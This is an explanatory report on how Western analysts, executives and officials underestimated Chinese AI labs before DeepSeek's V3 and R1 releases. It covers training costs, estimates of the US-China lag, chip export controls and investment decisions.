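# Western underestimation of Chinese AI labs before DeepSeek-V3 and R1

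## The labs, the terms and the order of events

DeepSeek is a Chinese company in Hangzhou that develops large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In 2023 and 2024, many Western analysts, investors and officials thought that Chinese developers were two or three years behind American ones and could not afford to train a leading model. DeepSeek upset those beliefs by releasing V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025.

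DeepSeek put V3 online on 25 December 2024 and the next day published a paper giving the number of chips, the hours and the cost of the training run. R1 followed on 20 January 2025. American technology shares did not plunge until Monday 27 January, a puzzling delay of 32 days after the V3 paper and seven after R1. The chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value that day, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. That same afternoon, *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup* (Ma, 2025) was still introducing the company's founder to American business readers. Either the models themselves came as a surprise, or most of the people who sold shares that Monday had not read what was already public.

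### DeepSeek, High-Flyer and the other Chinese developers

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was born in 1985 and studied engineering at Zhejiang University. In 2015 he co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by mathematical rules. Yu (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, interviewed him for a Chinese technology outlet and traced how the fund came to own an AI laboratory. High-Flyer set up an AI company in 2019 and spent about 200 million yuan on a supercomputer with 1,100 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing in AI. In 2021 it spent a billion yuan on a second machine with about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs. In 2023 no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs. Liang told Yu that trading needed only a few GPUs, and that High-Flyer bought the rest out of curiosity about the limits of AI. Fortune (2025) called the purchases critical,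 because the United States later restricted sales of these chips to China.

High-Flyer managed 100 billion yuan in 2021, though the sum later fell to around $8 billion, according to UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*. In May 2023, High-Flyer named its new AI organisation DeepSeek and gave it the goal of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals people at almost all mental work. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek itself because, Liang said, venture capital firms wanted products and a quick exit.

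Liang gave a second long interview in July 2024. ChinaTalk, an American newsletter on Chinese technology, published an English translation that November as *Deepseek*. Liang said the team behind DeepSeek's V2 model were all local, mostly new graduates and doctoral students, and that none had returned from a job overseas. The company had no consumer app and no plans to raise money, which gave foreign investors few occasions to study it.

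DeepSeek was one of many Chinese developers, and five others matter here:

- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models.
- Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models.
- 01.AI is a startup that Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, founded in 2023.
- Zhipu grew out of research at Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models.
- Moonshot, a Beijing startup, makes the Kimi chatbot.

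### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also links the word "frontier" to the most advanced AI of the day. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI announced it in March 2023, but a new model of the same ability would not have been one in December 2024.

Developers build a language model in stages. The first and usually the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Shorter stages then turn the pretrained model into a usable assistant.

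Training cost is usually measured in GPU-hours, with one GPU-hour being one chip working for one hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that each trillion tokens of pretraining took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links, made for the Chinese market. Pretraining on all 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days, and later stages brought the total to 2.788 million. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and calculated a cost of $5.576 million. This is a final-run cost, which covers the training run that produced the model but not earlier research and experiments.

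Developers train a reasoning model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. They do this by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and the training rewards the good ones. OpenAI (2024) introduced its o1 series as reasoning models. On a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad, the new reasoning model solved 83% of the problems, compared with 13% for OpenAI's ordinary model, GPT-4o. DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3's pretrained base (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The $5.576 million is the cost of V3 alone.

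Open weights are a model's trained parameters, released so that anyone can download and run the model. V3's weights took up 687.9 gigabytes, according to *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base*, a post by Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog on language models. Outsiders can test such a model on their own machines without relying on the developer's account of it, but they do not get the training data. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights private and sold access through its own services.

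A technical report is a paper in which a lab describes how it built a model. Labs differ greatly in how much they disclose. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. DeepSeek disclosed all three for V3, so Western readers could learn more from the reports about how V3 was built than about how GPT-4 was.

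### Timeline, November 2022 to January 2025

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT. It soon set records as the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to HISTORY.com's editors (2025), in *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI announced GPT-4, in a statement that Willison (2023) quoted the same day.
- May 2023: High-Flyer named DeepSeek.
- November 2023: DeepSeek released its first models, one for writing code and one for general use, both with open weights.
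- May 2024: DeepSeek released V2, also with open weights. Running it cost one yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their own prices in response, as ChinaTalk relates.
- 12 September 2024: OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model.
- 20 November 2024: DeepSeek opened R1-Lite-Preview, its own reasoning model, to users of its website. DeepSeek (2024) put it level with o1-preview on two mathematics benchmarks and promised an open version.
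- 25 December 2024: DeepSeek posted V3's weights without any announcement.
- 26 December 2024: The announcement by DeepSeek (2024) and the technical report followed. The trade press had the story within hours, in SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek open-sources new AI model with 671B parameters* (2024). DeepSeek also disclosed in the report that it had used a model from its R1 series to improve V3's reasoning, almost four weeks before R1 came out.
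- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek released R1 with a technical report and open weights, under a licence that permits commercial use. DeepSeek (2025) described its performance as on par with OpenAI's o1.
- 27 January 2025: American technology shares fell.

### Three beliefs about Chinese AI

In 2024, the claim that Chinese AI was behind could mean that Chinese models trailed American ones by a long time, that Chinese labs lacked the money and computing power to train a frontier model, or that American chip restrictions severely constrained them. Commentators often treated these as one claim, but each needs different evidence, and a person could be wrong about one and right about the others.

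The lag is the number of months between the first American model to reach a given level of capability and the first Chinese model to reach it. An analyst underestimated Chinese labs on this measure if they stated a lag longer than the real one at the time. An estimate of two years might have been right in early 2023 but wrong by the end of 2024. A forecast that the lag would last or grow has to be checked against later models.

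The measured lag also depends on the level of capability one picks. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, in March 2023. V3 scored 88.5% in December 2024, 21 months later. That interval doesn't measure the lag, because another Chinese model could have passed GPT-4's score in between, and DeepSeek was by then comparing V3 with newer American models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap was much shorter for reasoning models. R1-Lite-Preview came out ten weeks after o1-preview, and R1 came out a little over four months after o1-preview. The ten-week figure relies on DeepSeek's own results on two mathematics tests, so it applies to mathematics more than to general ability.

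People in China also believed in a long lag. Liang said in a July 2024 interview that they often put the gap at one or two years. He thought the number mattered less than the habit of imitating others, which would keep China a follower for as long as the habit lasted.

The belief about cost concerns how much computing power, or money, a Chinese lab would need to reach a given level. Underestimation here means that someone said how much a lab would need, and a Chinese lab then reached that level with clearly less. In that interview, Liang estimated that the best Chinese labs needed twice the computing power of the world's best because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because they learned less from their data, for a total of four times as much. Five months later DeepSeek reported 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3. Willison (2024), in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*,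 compared that with the 30.84 million GPU-hours, eleven times as many, that Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model Meta had released. He also quoted Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who said a model of this ability was expected to need a cluster of closer to 16,000 GPUs, compared with the 2,048 DeepSeek used.

These comparisons are evidence against the view that a Chinese lab had to spend more than Meta. They are weaker evidence about OpenAI, which had stopped publishing its training compute and may have been more efficient than Meta.

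Cost comparisons also need to be like for like, because DeepSeek can look expensive next to the price of a training run and very cheap next to the price of building a lab. Yu's 2023 article put a single training run at about 10 million yuan. In the same article, Liang was asked about the $300 million that a company supposedly needed just to enter the field. V3's final run cost roughly 40 million yuan, which is four times Yu's figure for a run but less than 2% of the $300 million.

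The belief about chips concerns the effect of American export controls, which have limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. People who held it underestimated Chinese labs if they expected the controls to keep those labs from training a model of a certain level by a certain date, and a Chinese lab met that level in time. V3 does not show that the controls had no effect, because a lab that is short of chips can still produce a strong model if it uses its chips well. Liang said in July 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

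It is uncertain how many chips DeepSeek had. High-Flyer acknowledged having 10,000 A100s. According to ChinaTalk's introduction to the interview, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel guessed at more than 50,000 chips of the newer generation that includes the H800. The 2,048 chips in the V3 report are only those used to train V3, and DeepSeek could have had any number of others for research or serving customers.

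Even careful writers have confused how efficiently Chinese labs used computing power with how much of it they had. Mok argued that the controls were widening the gap in computing power between the two countries, and cited DeepSeek's admission of a fourfold compute disadvantage. But Liang's fourfold figure described how much more computing the best Chinese labs needed for the same result, not how many chips they owned.

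If V3 was close to the frontier, the beliefs about cost and chips are hard to reconcile. If DeepSeek trained V3 on the hardware it reported, a near-frontier model needed much less computing power than most people had assumed. If it used far more, the old cost estimates may still be right, but a Chinese lab had obtained far more chips than people who believed the controls were tight thought possible.

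## What analysts, executives and forecasters said in 2023 and 2024

### The 2023 case for a long lag

In June 2023, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Chinese language models were years behind American ones. Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, and Xiao and Ding were political scientists who had studied Chinese models together. They based this on conversations with Chinese AI researchers, who thought the lag was at least two or three years. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had told the Senate in May that regulation might slow American companies and let China move faster. Toner, Xiao and Ding replied that China was too far behind to take advantage.

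Some analysts argued that Chinese labs mostly reproduced and adjusted foreign research, and that journalists had believed exaggerated claims. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced WuDao 2.0 in 2021, supposedly with ten times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it had counted several models together. Baidu, the Chinese search company, showed only recorded examples when it launched its Ernie Bot. Censorship added to the labs' problems. One chief executive joked that Chinese models could not even count to ten, because eight and nine might suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests.

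Chinese labs also relied on American chips. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told a Senate committee in September that 17 of the Chinese models he had studied used Nvidia chips and only three used Chinese ones.

All this is better evidence that Chinese labs depended on Western technology than that they were far behind. A lab that relies on the leaders' work may still be close behind them, and one that trains on Nvidia chips may have plenty of them. The estimate of a two- or three-year gap rested on what the Chinese researchers believed.

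Two of the three authors, Ding and Xiao, had been milder in April. Their paper *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (2023) examined 26 large Chinese models from 2020 to 2022 and described the best as "not far behind" the leading Western ones. It looked at parameter counts and scores on English-language tests, including one on which Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 had set a record. The computing power used for training varied a lot. Inspur, a Chinese server company, used slightly more to train its Yuan 1.0 than OpenAI had used for GPT-3, while Huawei stopped training a model of similar size after using about a fifth as much.

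The two verdicts probably differ because the best models improved between them. The newest model in the April study dates from 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT came out. A Chinese model that matched GPT-3 looked respectable in 2022, but much less so once GPT-4 was available.

In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview that the magazine Asterisk published in June 2023, Ding also estimated the lag from release dates, saying that Chinese labs had needed about one and a half to two years to match GPT-3 on benchmarks. OpenAI had announced GPT-3 in May 2020, so they caught up between late 2021 and the spring of 2022. He thought the delay came from commercial pressure, because Alibaba and Tencent expected their labs to make money and the labs therefore waited until OpenAI or DeepMind had shown that an approach worked. He had also found no Chinese paper on training a language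 model with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. He warned that he might have missed some, since his study ended in 2022.

If Chinese labs had matched GPT-4 within Ding's figure of 18 to 24 months after its release in March 2023, they would have done so between September 2024 and March 2025. Ding did not make that projection himself, but V3 came out in the middle of that period. His figure looks too long only because V3 rivaled American models newer than GPT-4.

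Some researchers in China were as pessimistic as those whom Toner, Xiao and Ding had consulted, though they used vaguer units. Liu (2023), in *China-Made LLMs Lag Far Behind ChatGPT, Industry Sources Say*, reported an estimate that Chinese models were one to two generations behind. Qiu Xipeng, who led development of the Moss model at Fudan University, told Liu that Chinese models were already similar to ChatGPT as chatbots but would need months to match it as productivity tools.

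Most of Ding's Senate testimony concerned a different weakness, the slow spread of new technology through the Chinese economy, which he called a diffusion deficit. He divided the indicators in a well-known index of national innovation into two groups. China's average world rank was 13.8 for producing new technology, close to America's 11.9, but 47.2 for spreading it, against America's 26.9. He also found that 159 American universities had at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with only 29 Chinese universities. He told the senators to "keep calm" and said the American lead "should endure".

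DeepSeek's success is weak evidence against this argument, because a country's factories can be slow to adopt cloud software even if one of its small labs trains an excellent model. Ding also told the committee that his analysis mainly concerned economic growth. His forecast about the American lead had no date or size, so a lead of three months would satisfy it as well as one of three years.

### Eric Schmidt changes his mind

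In 2017 Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and later chaired a national commission on AI, expected the American lead in AI to last another five years, after which China would catch up "extremely quickly", according to TechYes' *Eric Schmidt says America needs to ‘get its act together’* (2017).

In 2024, Eric Schmidt still thought the United States was far ahead of China in AI. In a Bloomberg interview on 7 May (Hyde and Alba, 2024), he put the lead at "two or three years probably" and called that "an eternity" in his world (CEOInterviews, *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*). He said China was short of advanced chips and Chinese-language training text, foreign investment was falling, and Chinese companies put too much effort into profitable apps and too little into general platforms (kiji.is, 2024). He considered the chip shortage the biggest obstacle (Analytics India Magazine,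 *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*).

Six months later, Schmidt told Bloomberg that he had been wrong. According to CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he said a meeting had convinced him that China was two to two and a half years behind, but that in the previous few weeks Chinese companies had released rivals to the best American models, something he "never thought would be possible". He named Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Hunyuan, and thought China had caught up or was very close.

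On 18 November Schmidt went further at Harvard, saying that the United States was falling behind, The Harvard Crimson reported. A year earlier, at the same forum, he had said the United States was ahead. He said that he and other experts had expected limits on hardware to hold China back and that the limits had "worked for a while", but that Chinese companies seemed to have found enough chips. Before Trump took office, he also said on ABC that China had caught up over the previous six months, according to Fox Business' *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for 'unplugging' AI systems*.

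Schmidt's two positions cannot both have been right. To go from two years behind in May to level in November, Chinese labs would have had to cover two and a half years of American progress in six months. More likely, he overstated the gap in May and understated it in November. He cited no test result for either position in these interviews.

Schmidt abandoned his two-year estimate at least five weeks before V3 was released, because of models from Alibaba and Tencent. People who followed him therefore had reason to drop the figure even if they had never heard of DeepSeek.

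### Chinese executives on their own position

In a podcast published on 3 April 2024, Alibaba chairman Joe Tsai also estimated that China was "probably two years behind the top models". He said the lag could last a long time because everyone else was moving fast. The newsletter recodechinaai (2024) quoted him at length in *Alibaba Chief Says China AI 2 Years Behind US*, and Le (2024) reported the estimate for the South China Morning Post in *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development ‘by two years’*. Tsai did not think chip restrictions would stop Chinese labs soon. He expected existing chip stocks to be enough for another 12 to 18 months of training, or until at least April 2025.

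Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI gave shorter estimates. In May 2024 he said that China was still waiting for its "ChatGPT moment", which Americans had had 17 months earlier (Rai, 2024, *China is still waiting for its ‘ChatGPT moment’*). The 17 months was the time since ChatGPT's release, not an estimate of how far Chinese models lagged. In September he put the best Chinese models six to nine months behind and weaker ones about 15 months behind, according to NBC New York's *China's AI models lag their U.S. counterparts by 6 to 9 months*.

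A month later, Lee cut the figure to five months, at least for his own company. At the launch of 01.AI's Yi-Lightning on 16 October, he said it had overtaken the May version of GPT-4o on LMSYS, a public ranking in which people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024) covers the event at length. The five months measure how long after that version of GPT-4o a Chinese model overtook it, but on only one ranking. Yi-Lightning was sixth on that ranking, and OpenAI had already released o1-preview.

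Lee also said the training run had taken 2,000 GPUs a month and a half and cost a little over $3 million. That is about 2.2 million GPU-hours, roughly a fifth less than DeepSeek reported for V3 ten weeks later. TMTPost's report was in English. Anyone who thought in December that a Chinese lab could not train a strong model on about 2,000 chips for a few million dollars had either missed Lee's announcement or not believed it.

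Lee still would not predict a smaller gap, because competitors were training on 100,000 GPUs. He thought staying about six months behind was already a good result. He said many of his friends overseas expected China to fall three, five or even ten years behind.

Some people in China shared those fears. Zhao Hejuan, a Chinese media entrepreneur, said in May 2024 that the gap was one to two years, the same range Liang gave, and could grow to as much as ten after OpenAI released its next major model (cited in Triolo and Schaefer, *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024*, 2024).

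Western analysts may therefore have been repeating modest Chinese self-assessments. Toner, Xiao and Ding did pass on the opinions of Chinese researchers. Schmidt's May estimate was close to the one Tsai gave five weeks earlier, but Schmidt credited an unspecified meeting and said nothing that connects it with Tsai.

Some Chinese companies were less modest. Triolo and Schaefer also reported that SenseTime, best known for facial recognition, had called its newest model comparable to GPT-4 Turbo, and that Tencent had described Hunyuan as among the best in the world. Baidu's chief executive said that Ernie Bot was better than GPT-4 at writing poems in the style of the Tang dynasty. Tsai's two-year figure was no better documented than these claims. Westerners who accepted it and ignored them were still making a reasonable choice, since people usually trust an admission of weakness more than a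 boast.

Tsai may also have had reasons for caution. His host ran Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owned $3.5 billion of Alibaba shares at the end of 2023, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Alibaba co-founder and Chair* (2024). An executive talking to a large shareholder has little to gain from promising to beat OpenAI. Lee, by contrast, was launching a product. Tsai's estimate of two years was probably too long and Lee's of five months too short, though Lee's came with a named model, a date and a ranking that anyone could check.

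### Altman and the $10 million question

The most famous quotation about cost concerned India. In June 2023, at an Economic Times event, the venture capitalist Rajan Anandan asked Altman whether Indians could build something like ChatGPT. Altman replied that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models" (large general-purpose models) and that it was their job to try anyway, adding that he believed both. After the head of Tech Mahindra, an Indian technology company, publicly accepted the challenge, Altman said he had been answering a question about competing with OpenAI on $10 million (Dixit, 2023, *'Taken out of context'*).

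Mathew (2025) reports in *‘Not possible to build AI with $10 mn’* that the clip circulated again on 30 January 2025, three days after technology shares fell. By then it looked foolish beside the cost DeepSeek had reported for V3.

But Anandan had asked about a company's chances, not the price of one training run. High-Flyer's second cluster alone had cost more than $100 million, and 01.AI had raised at least $250 million before it spent $3 million on Yi-Lightning. Neither example shows that a startup with only $10 million could have competed with OpenAI.

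Altman defended his 2023 remark on a visit to India on 5 February 2025. According to Storyboard18, he said that he had been talking about "a very specific time" and that staying at the frontier of pretraining was still expensive. He added that small models and reasoning models had become feasible, partly through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. The first part of this defence is consistent with what he said in 2023, but the second is new and amounts to an admission that competing with OpenAI had become easier. Business Today (2026) saw a notable shift between the 2023 remark and Altman's praise for Indian AI at a summit in February 2026.

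The remark is poor evidence that Altman underestimated China. He did not mention China, and a month earlier he had warned the Senate that it might pull ahead.

### Analysts who thought the gap was closing

Not everyone in the West expected China to stay far behind. Soon after ChatGPT's release, The China Project's *ChatGPT and China* raised the possibility that American export controls would strengthen Chinese companies.

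Triolo and Schaefer made a much more detailed case in June 2024, in a paper for the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American research institute. They wrote that, by some measures, Baidu's Ernie Bot and Zhipu's GLM-4 had already reached GPT-4's level, and that Moonshot would probably follow soon. They reported that some close observers thought the top fifteen Chinese companies had caught up with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, by the end of 2023, and that more companies might reach GPT-4's level by mid-2024. They expected Chinese models to compare more favourably with American ones over the next six to nine months, and V3 came out six months later.

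They cautioned that companies could game benchmarks and that catching GPT-4 was much harder than catching GPT-3.5. Like Tsai, they expected Chinese developers to have enough chips for most training over the next 12 to 18 months but to struggle later. Their weakest judgement was that Chinese companies could probably stay competitive only by building on open-source tools, which made it crucial whether Meta, Google and the French company Mistral kept releasing better open models. Six months later, one of the strongest open models came from China. Their list of the startups at the centre of Chinese generative AI did not include DeepSeek.

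The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, was bolder. *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024), which it published on 26 August, called the idea of China as a mere copier "false and outdated" and said it was only a matter of time before China caught up. Hodan Omaar, who wrote the report, drew on two company case studies, interviews with experts, and data on research, patents, talent and infrastructure. In the press release ITIF (2024) issued the same day, she suggested that the United States might soon be copying China.

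The best evidence in the report came from SuperCLUE, a test of how well models handle Chinese. In April 2024 the best American model scored 79 and the best Chinese model 73. In June the scores were 81 and 77. By then five Chinese models had overtaken GPT-4, which scored 73, including DeepSeek-V2 with 76. The mid-2024 forecast that Triolo and Schaefer reported had therefore come true on this test. But Chinese companies had an obvious advantage on a test in Chinese, and the gap had narrowed by only two points in two months, which is weak evidence that they would catch up overall.

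Omaar's other figures favoured the United States, which produced 61 notable machine-learning models in 2023 to China's 15 and had attracted about seven times as much investment in AI companies over the past decade. A July commentary in Fortune (2024) drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. It described Chinese consumer apps as equal to many leading American ones, but predicted that shortages of chips, limits on capital and talent, and political isolation would keep the United States ahead.

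### Units, selection and motives

Most of the speakers did not say which American models they thought China had matched, but counting back from the date of each estimate shows how strong some of their claims were.

| Date | Speaker | Stated lag | American models at the same level |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding | At least two or three years | June 2021 or earlier, the period of GPT-3 |
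| April 2024 | Tsai | About two years | April 2022, before ChatGPT |
| May 2024 | Schmidt | Two or three years | May 2021 to May 2022, before ChatGPT |
| July 2024 | Liang, on the usual view in China | One or two years | July 2022 to July 2023, from before ChatGPT to GPT-4 |
| September 2024 | Lee, on the best Chinese models | Six to nine months | December 2023 to March 2024, later versions of GPT-4 |
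| October 2024 | Lee, on 01.AI | Five months | May 2024, GPT-4o |

Read this way, the June 2023 estimate is defensible, but Tsai's and Schmidt's are not. In April 2024, twelve Chinese models scored higher than GPT-3.5 on SuperCLUE, though by Tsai's and Schmidt's estimates China should not yet have matched a model that recent. Schmidt may have meant that China would need two or three years to reach the American level of May 2024. In that case, China would have matched GPT-4o in 2026 at the earliest, but DeepSeek was already comparing V3 with GPT-4o in December 2024.

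Selective quotation also distorts the record. After a shock, people look for the predictions that turned out worst, which is how Altman's answer about India came to be quoted as a judgment of Chinese AI. A fair account of Schmidt's views includes both his estimate that China was two or three years behind and his statement, before V3, that it was catching up.

Most of these speakers also had financial or policy interests in the subject. Schmidt had invested in Anthropic, an American competitor of the Chinese labs, and in May he warned against regulating AI too early. ITIF wanted more public and private investment in American AI and opposed policies that it thought helped Chinese competitors.

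It is hard to correct the estimates for the forecasters' motives, because the same lag could support opposite policies. Toner, Xiao and Ding used a long lag to argue that America had time to regulate, while Schmidt gave a similar one and warned against premature regulation. There was also pressure to overestimate China. In *The U.S. May Be Overstating China's Technological Prowess*, an interview with Costigan, Ding said that the American consensus greatly overstated Chinese technology. He believed that some officials privately agreed with him but thought they had to exaggerate China's strength to win support for their policies.

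## What export policy and investment decisions assumed

Governments and companies also acted on their beliefs about Chinese AI. A costly decision is often better evidence of a belief than a remark in an interview, but it is harder to interpret because people can have several reasons for it.

### The chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, restricted China's access to advanced computing chips, supercomputer parts and equipment for making advanced chips. In the bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), officials gave mostly military reasons, saying China used such chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and watch its own citizens. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), the bureau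 gave a broader aim at a briefing six days later, citing a September speech in which Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies.

Neither reason for restricting chips depended on China being far behind. Officials would have had little reason to keep chips from Chinese labs they thought incapable. The rules implied that Chinese engineers could make good use of the chips and could not easily replace them.

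Officials misjudged how well the rules would work. The fullest account of their expectations is *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 report written by Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with others. Government sources told CSIS they had expected Chinese customers to be left with the V100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2017. They knew Nvidia might design a new chip that stayed under one of the two limits, but assumed this would take several years.

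Nvidia builds its chips with spare parts and electrical fuses so that a manufacturing flaw need not ruin the whole chip. By blowing fuses on A100s it had already made, Nvidia slowed their links without reducing their processing power, and it sold the result to China as the A800. Making the H800 took only minor re-engineering. Both were so close to the original chips that Chinese buyers had almost no reason to smuggle those in. Former officials told CSIS that the administration understood the problem by December 2022, but the Bureau of Industry and Security did not change the export rule until October 2023. Nvidia reported more than $9 billion of sales to China for the year to 31 October 2023, though some of the chips sold were of little use for AI.

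The officials were wrong about Nvidia's manufacturing, not about Chinese researchers. Rewriting a technical rule is slow, so the ten-month delay does not necessarily mean that nobody felt much urgency.

On 17 October 2023 the bureau dropped the interconnect test. A chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the old limit on processing power or a new limit on performance density (processing power relative to chip size). That ended legal sales of the A800 and H800. The bureau also extended the licence requirement to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Officials were more explicit about AI this time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) describes advanced AI as "facilitated by supercomputing, built on advanced semiconductors".

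Two months later Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said in a speech quoted by the Atlantic Council that the United States was "a couple years ahead of China" and would not let it catch up. Tsai and Schmidt gave similar estimates the following spring. But neither the 2022 nor the 2023 announcement specified what level of AI the controls should keep from China, or for how long, which later made it hard to agree on whether the controls had failed.

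Some officials also had a reason to restrict chips even if the American lead was short. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the online AI policy publication Transformer, describes how important members of the Biden administration came to believe after ChatGPT that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was near, would arrive suddenly and would give the first country to build it lasting dominance. Someone who believed this could think a delay of a few months would be decisive. The controls are therefore poor evidence that Washington thought China was years behind.

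### The diffusion rule of January 2025

The Biden administration issued its last major chip rule on 13 January 2025, 18 days after the V3 report and a week before R1. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025). Eighteen allies were exempt from the restrictions, about 120 other countries faced caps, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could buy none of the chips, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*.

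The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also restricted exports of model weights for the first time, but only for certain advanced closed models. This made sense if the most valuable models would be American and private, and the danger was that they would leak to China. It did not address a strong Chinese model whose weights anyone could already download. The rule was not a response to V3, however. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), another law firm's guide, calls it the product of a broad interagency process, which must have begun well before December.

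The diffusion rule's worldwide reach suggests that officials still thought chips were decisive and knew that Chinese companies were getting them through other countries. In August 2024, for example, the Wall Street Journal had reported on a company in Australia that rented out H100s partly to serve Chinese customers. Nobody found out whether the rule would have stopped such rentals. In May 2025, just before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

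### The commission that wanted a Manhattan Project

Some people in Washington were already alarmed. In November 2024, a month before V3, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report. In the technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI before anyone else. Under the proposal, the government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give their supplies a top priority rating.

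The commission took this position even though it judged that the United States led in models, computing power and advanced chips. It cited a New York Times article from February 2024 in which more than a dozen industry insiders and engineers put Chinese companies at least a year behind. It also cited Tsai's estimate, but changed "probably two years" to "at least two years". It mentioned Triolo and Schaefer's more favourable view, but added that better American models were on the way.

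The commission never named DeepSeek in its long discussion of AI, although the lab's V2 model had set off a price war among China's largest technology companies six months earlier. It referred to a "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI "a closed model". The commission was much better informed about the chips available to Chinese labs than about the models they had built. It compared Huawei's AI chips with Nvidia's, explained the software that ties programmers to each company, and described how Chinese companies rented restricted chips through cloud services.

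General rivalry with China explains the recommendation better. The chapter traces China's pursuit of technology back to the project that produced its first atomic bomb in 1964. On AI, it describes a 2017 plan to lead the world by 2030 and a 2024 initiative to spread AI through industry, but no Chinese project to build AGI. The comparison with the Manhattan Project also predates the models. Transformer reports that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

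The commission still wanted its AGI programme after R1 was released. Its vice chair, Randall Schriver, and another member, Michael Kuiken, discussed the recommendation with Axios (2025) in an interview published on 4 February. The commission had called for the programme when it thought China was a year or two behind, and did so again after a Chinese lab had come close to o1. Its alarm in November 2024 is therefore not evidence that it had anticipated DeepSeek's advance.

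### What companies and investors paid for

American technology companies had meanwhile bet heavily on computing power. CSIS reports that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI chips and data centres in 2025, nearly 50% more than in 2024, itself a record year. Demand for chips was already intense before V3. In September 2024 Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, said that he and Elon Musk had spent a dinner begging Nvidia's chief executive for more GPUs. Musk's company xAI later expanded its Memphis cluster to 200,000 H100s, almost a hundred times the number of chips DeepSeek reported using for V3.

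Some investors linked this spending directly to China. In a 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for a trillion dollars of computing and energy infrastructure so that the United States would reach advanced AI first. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund is now worth more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer.

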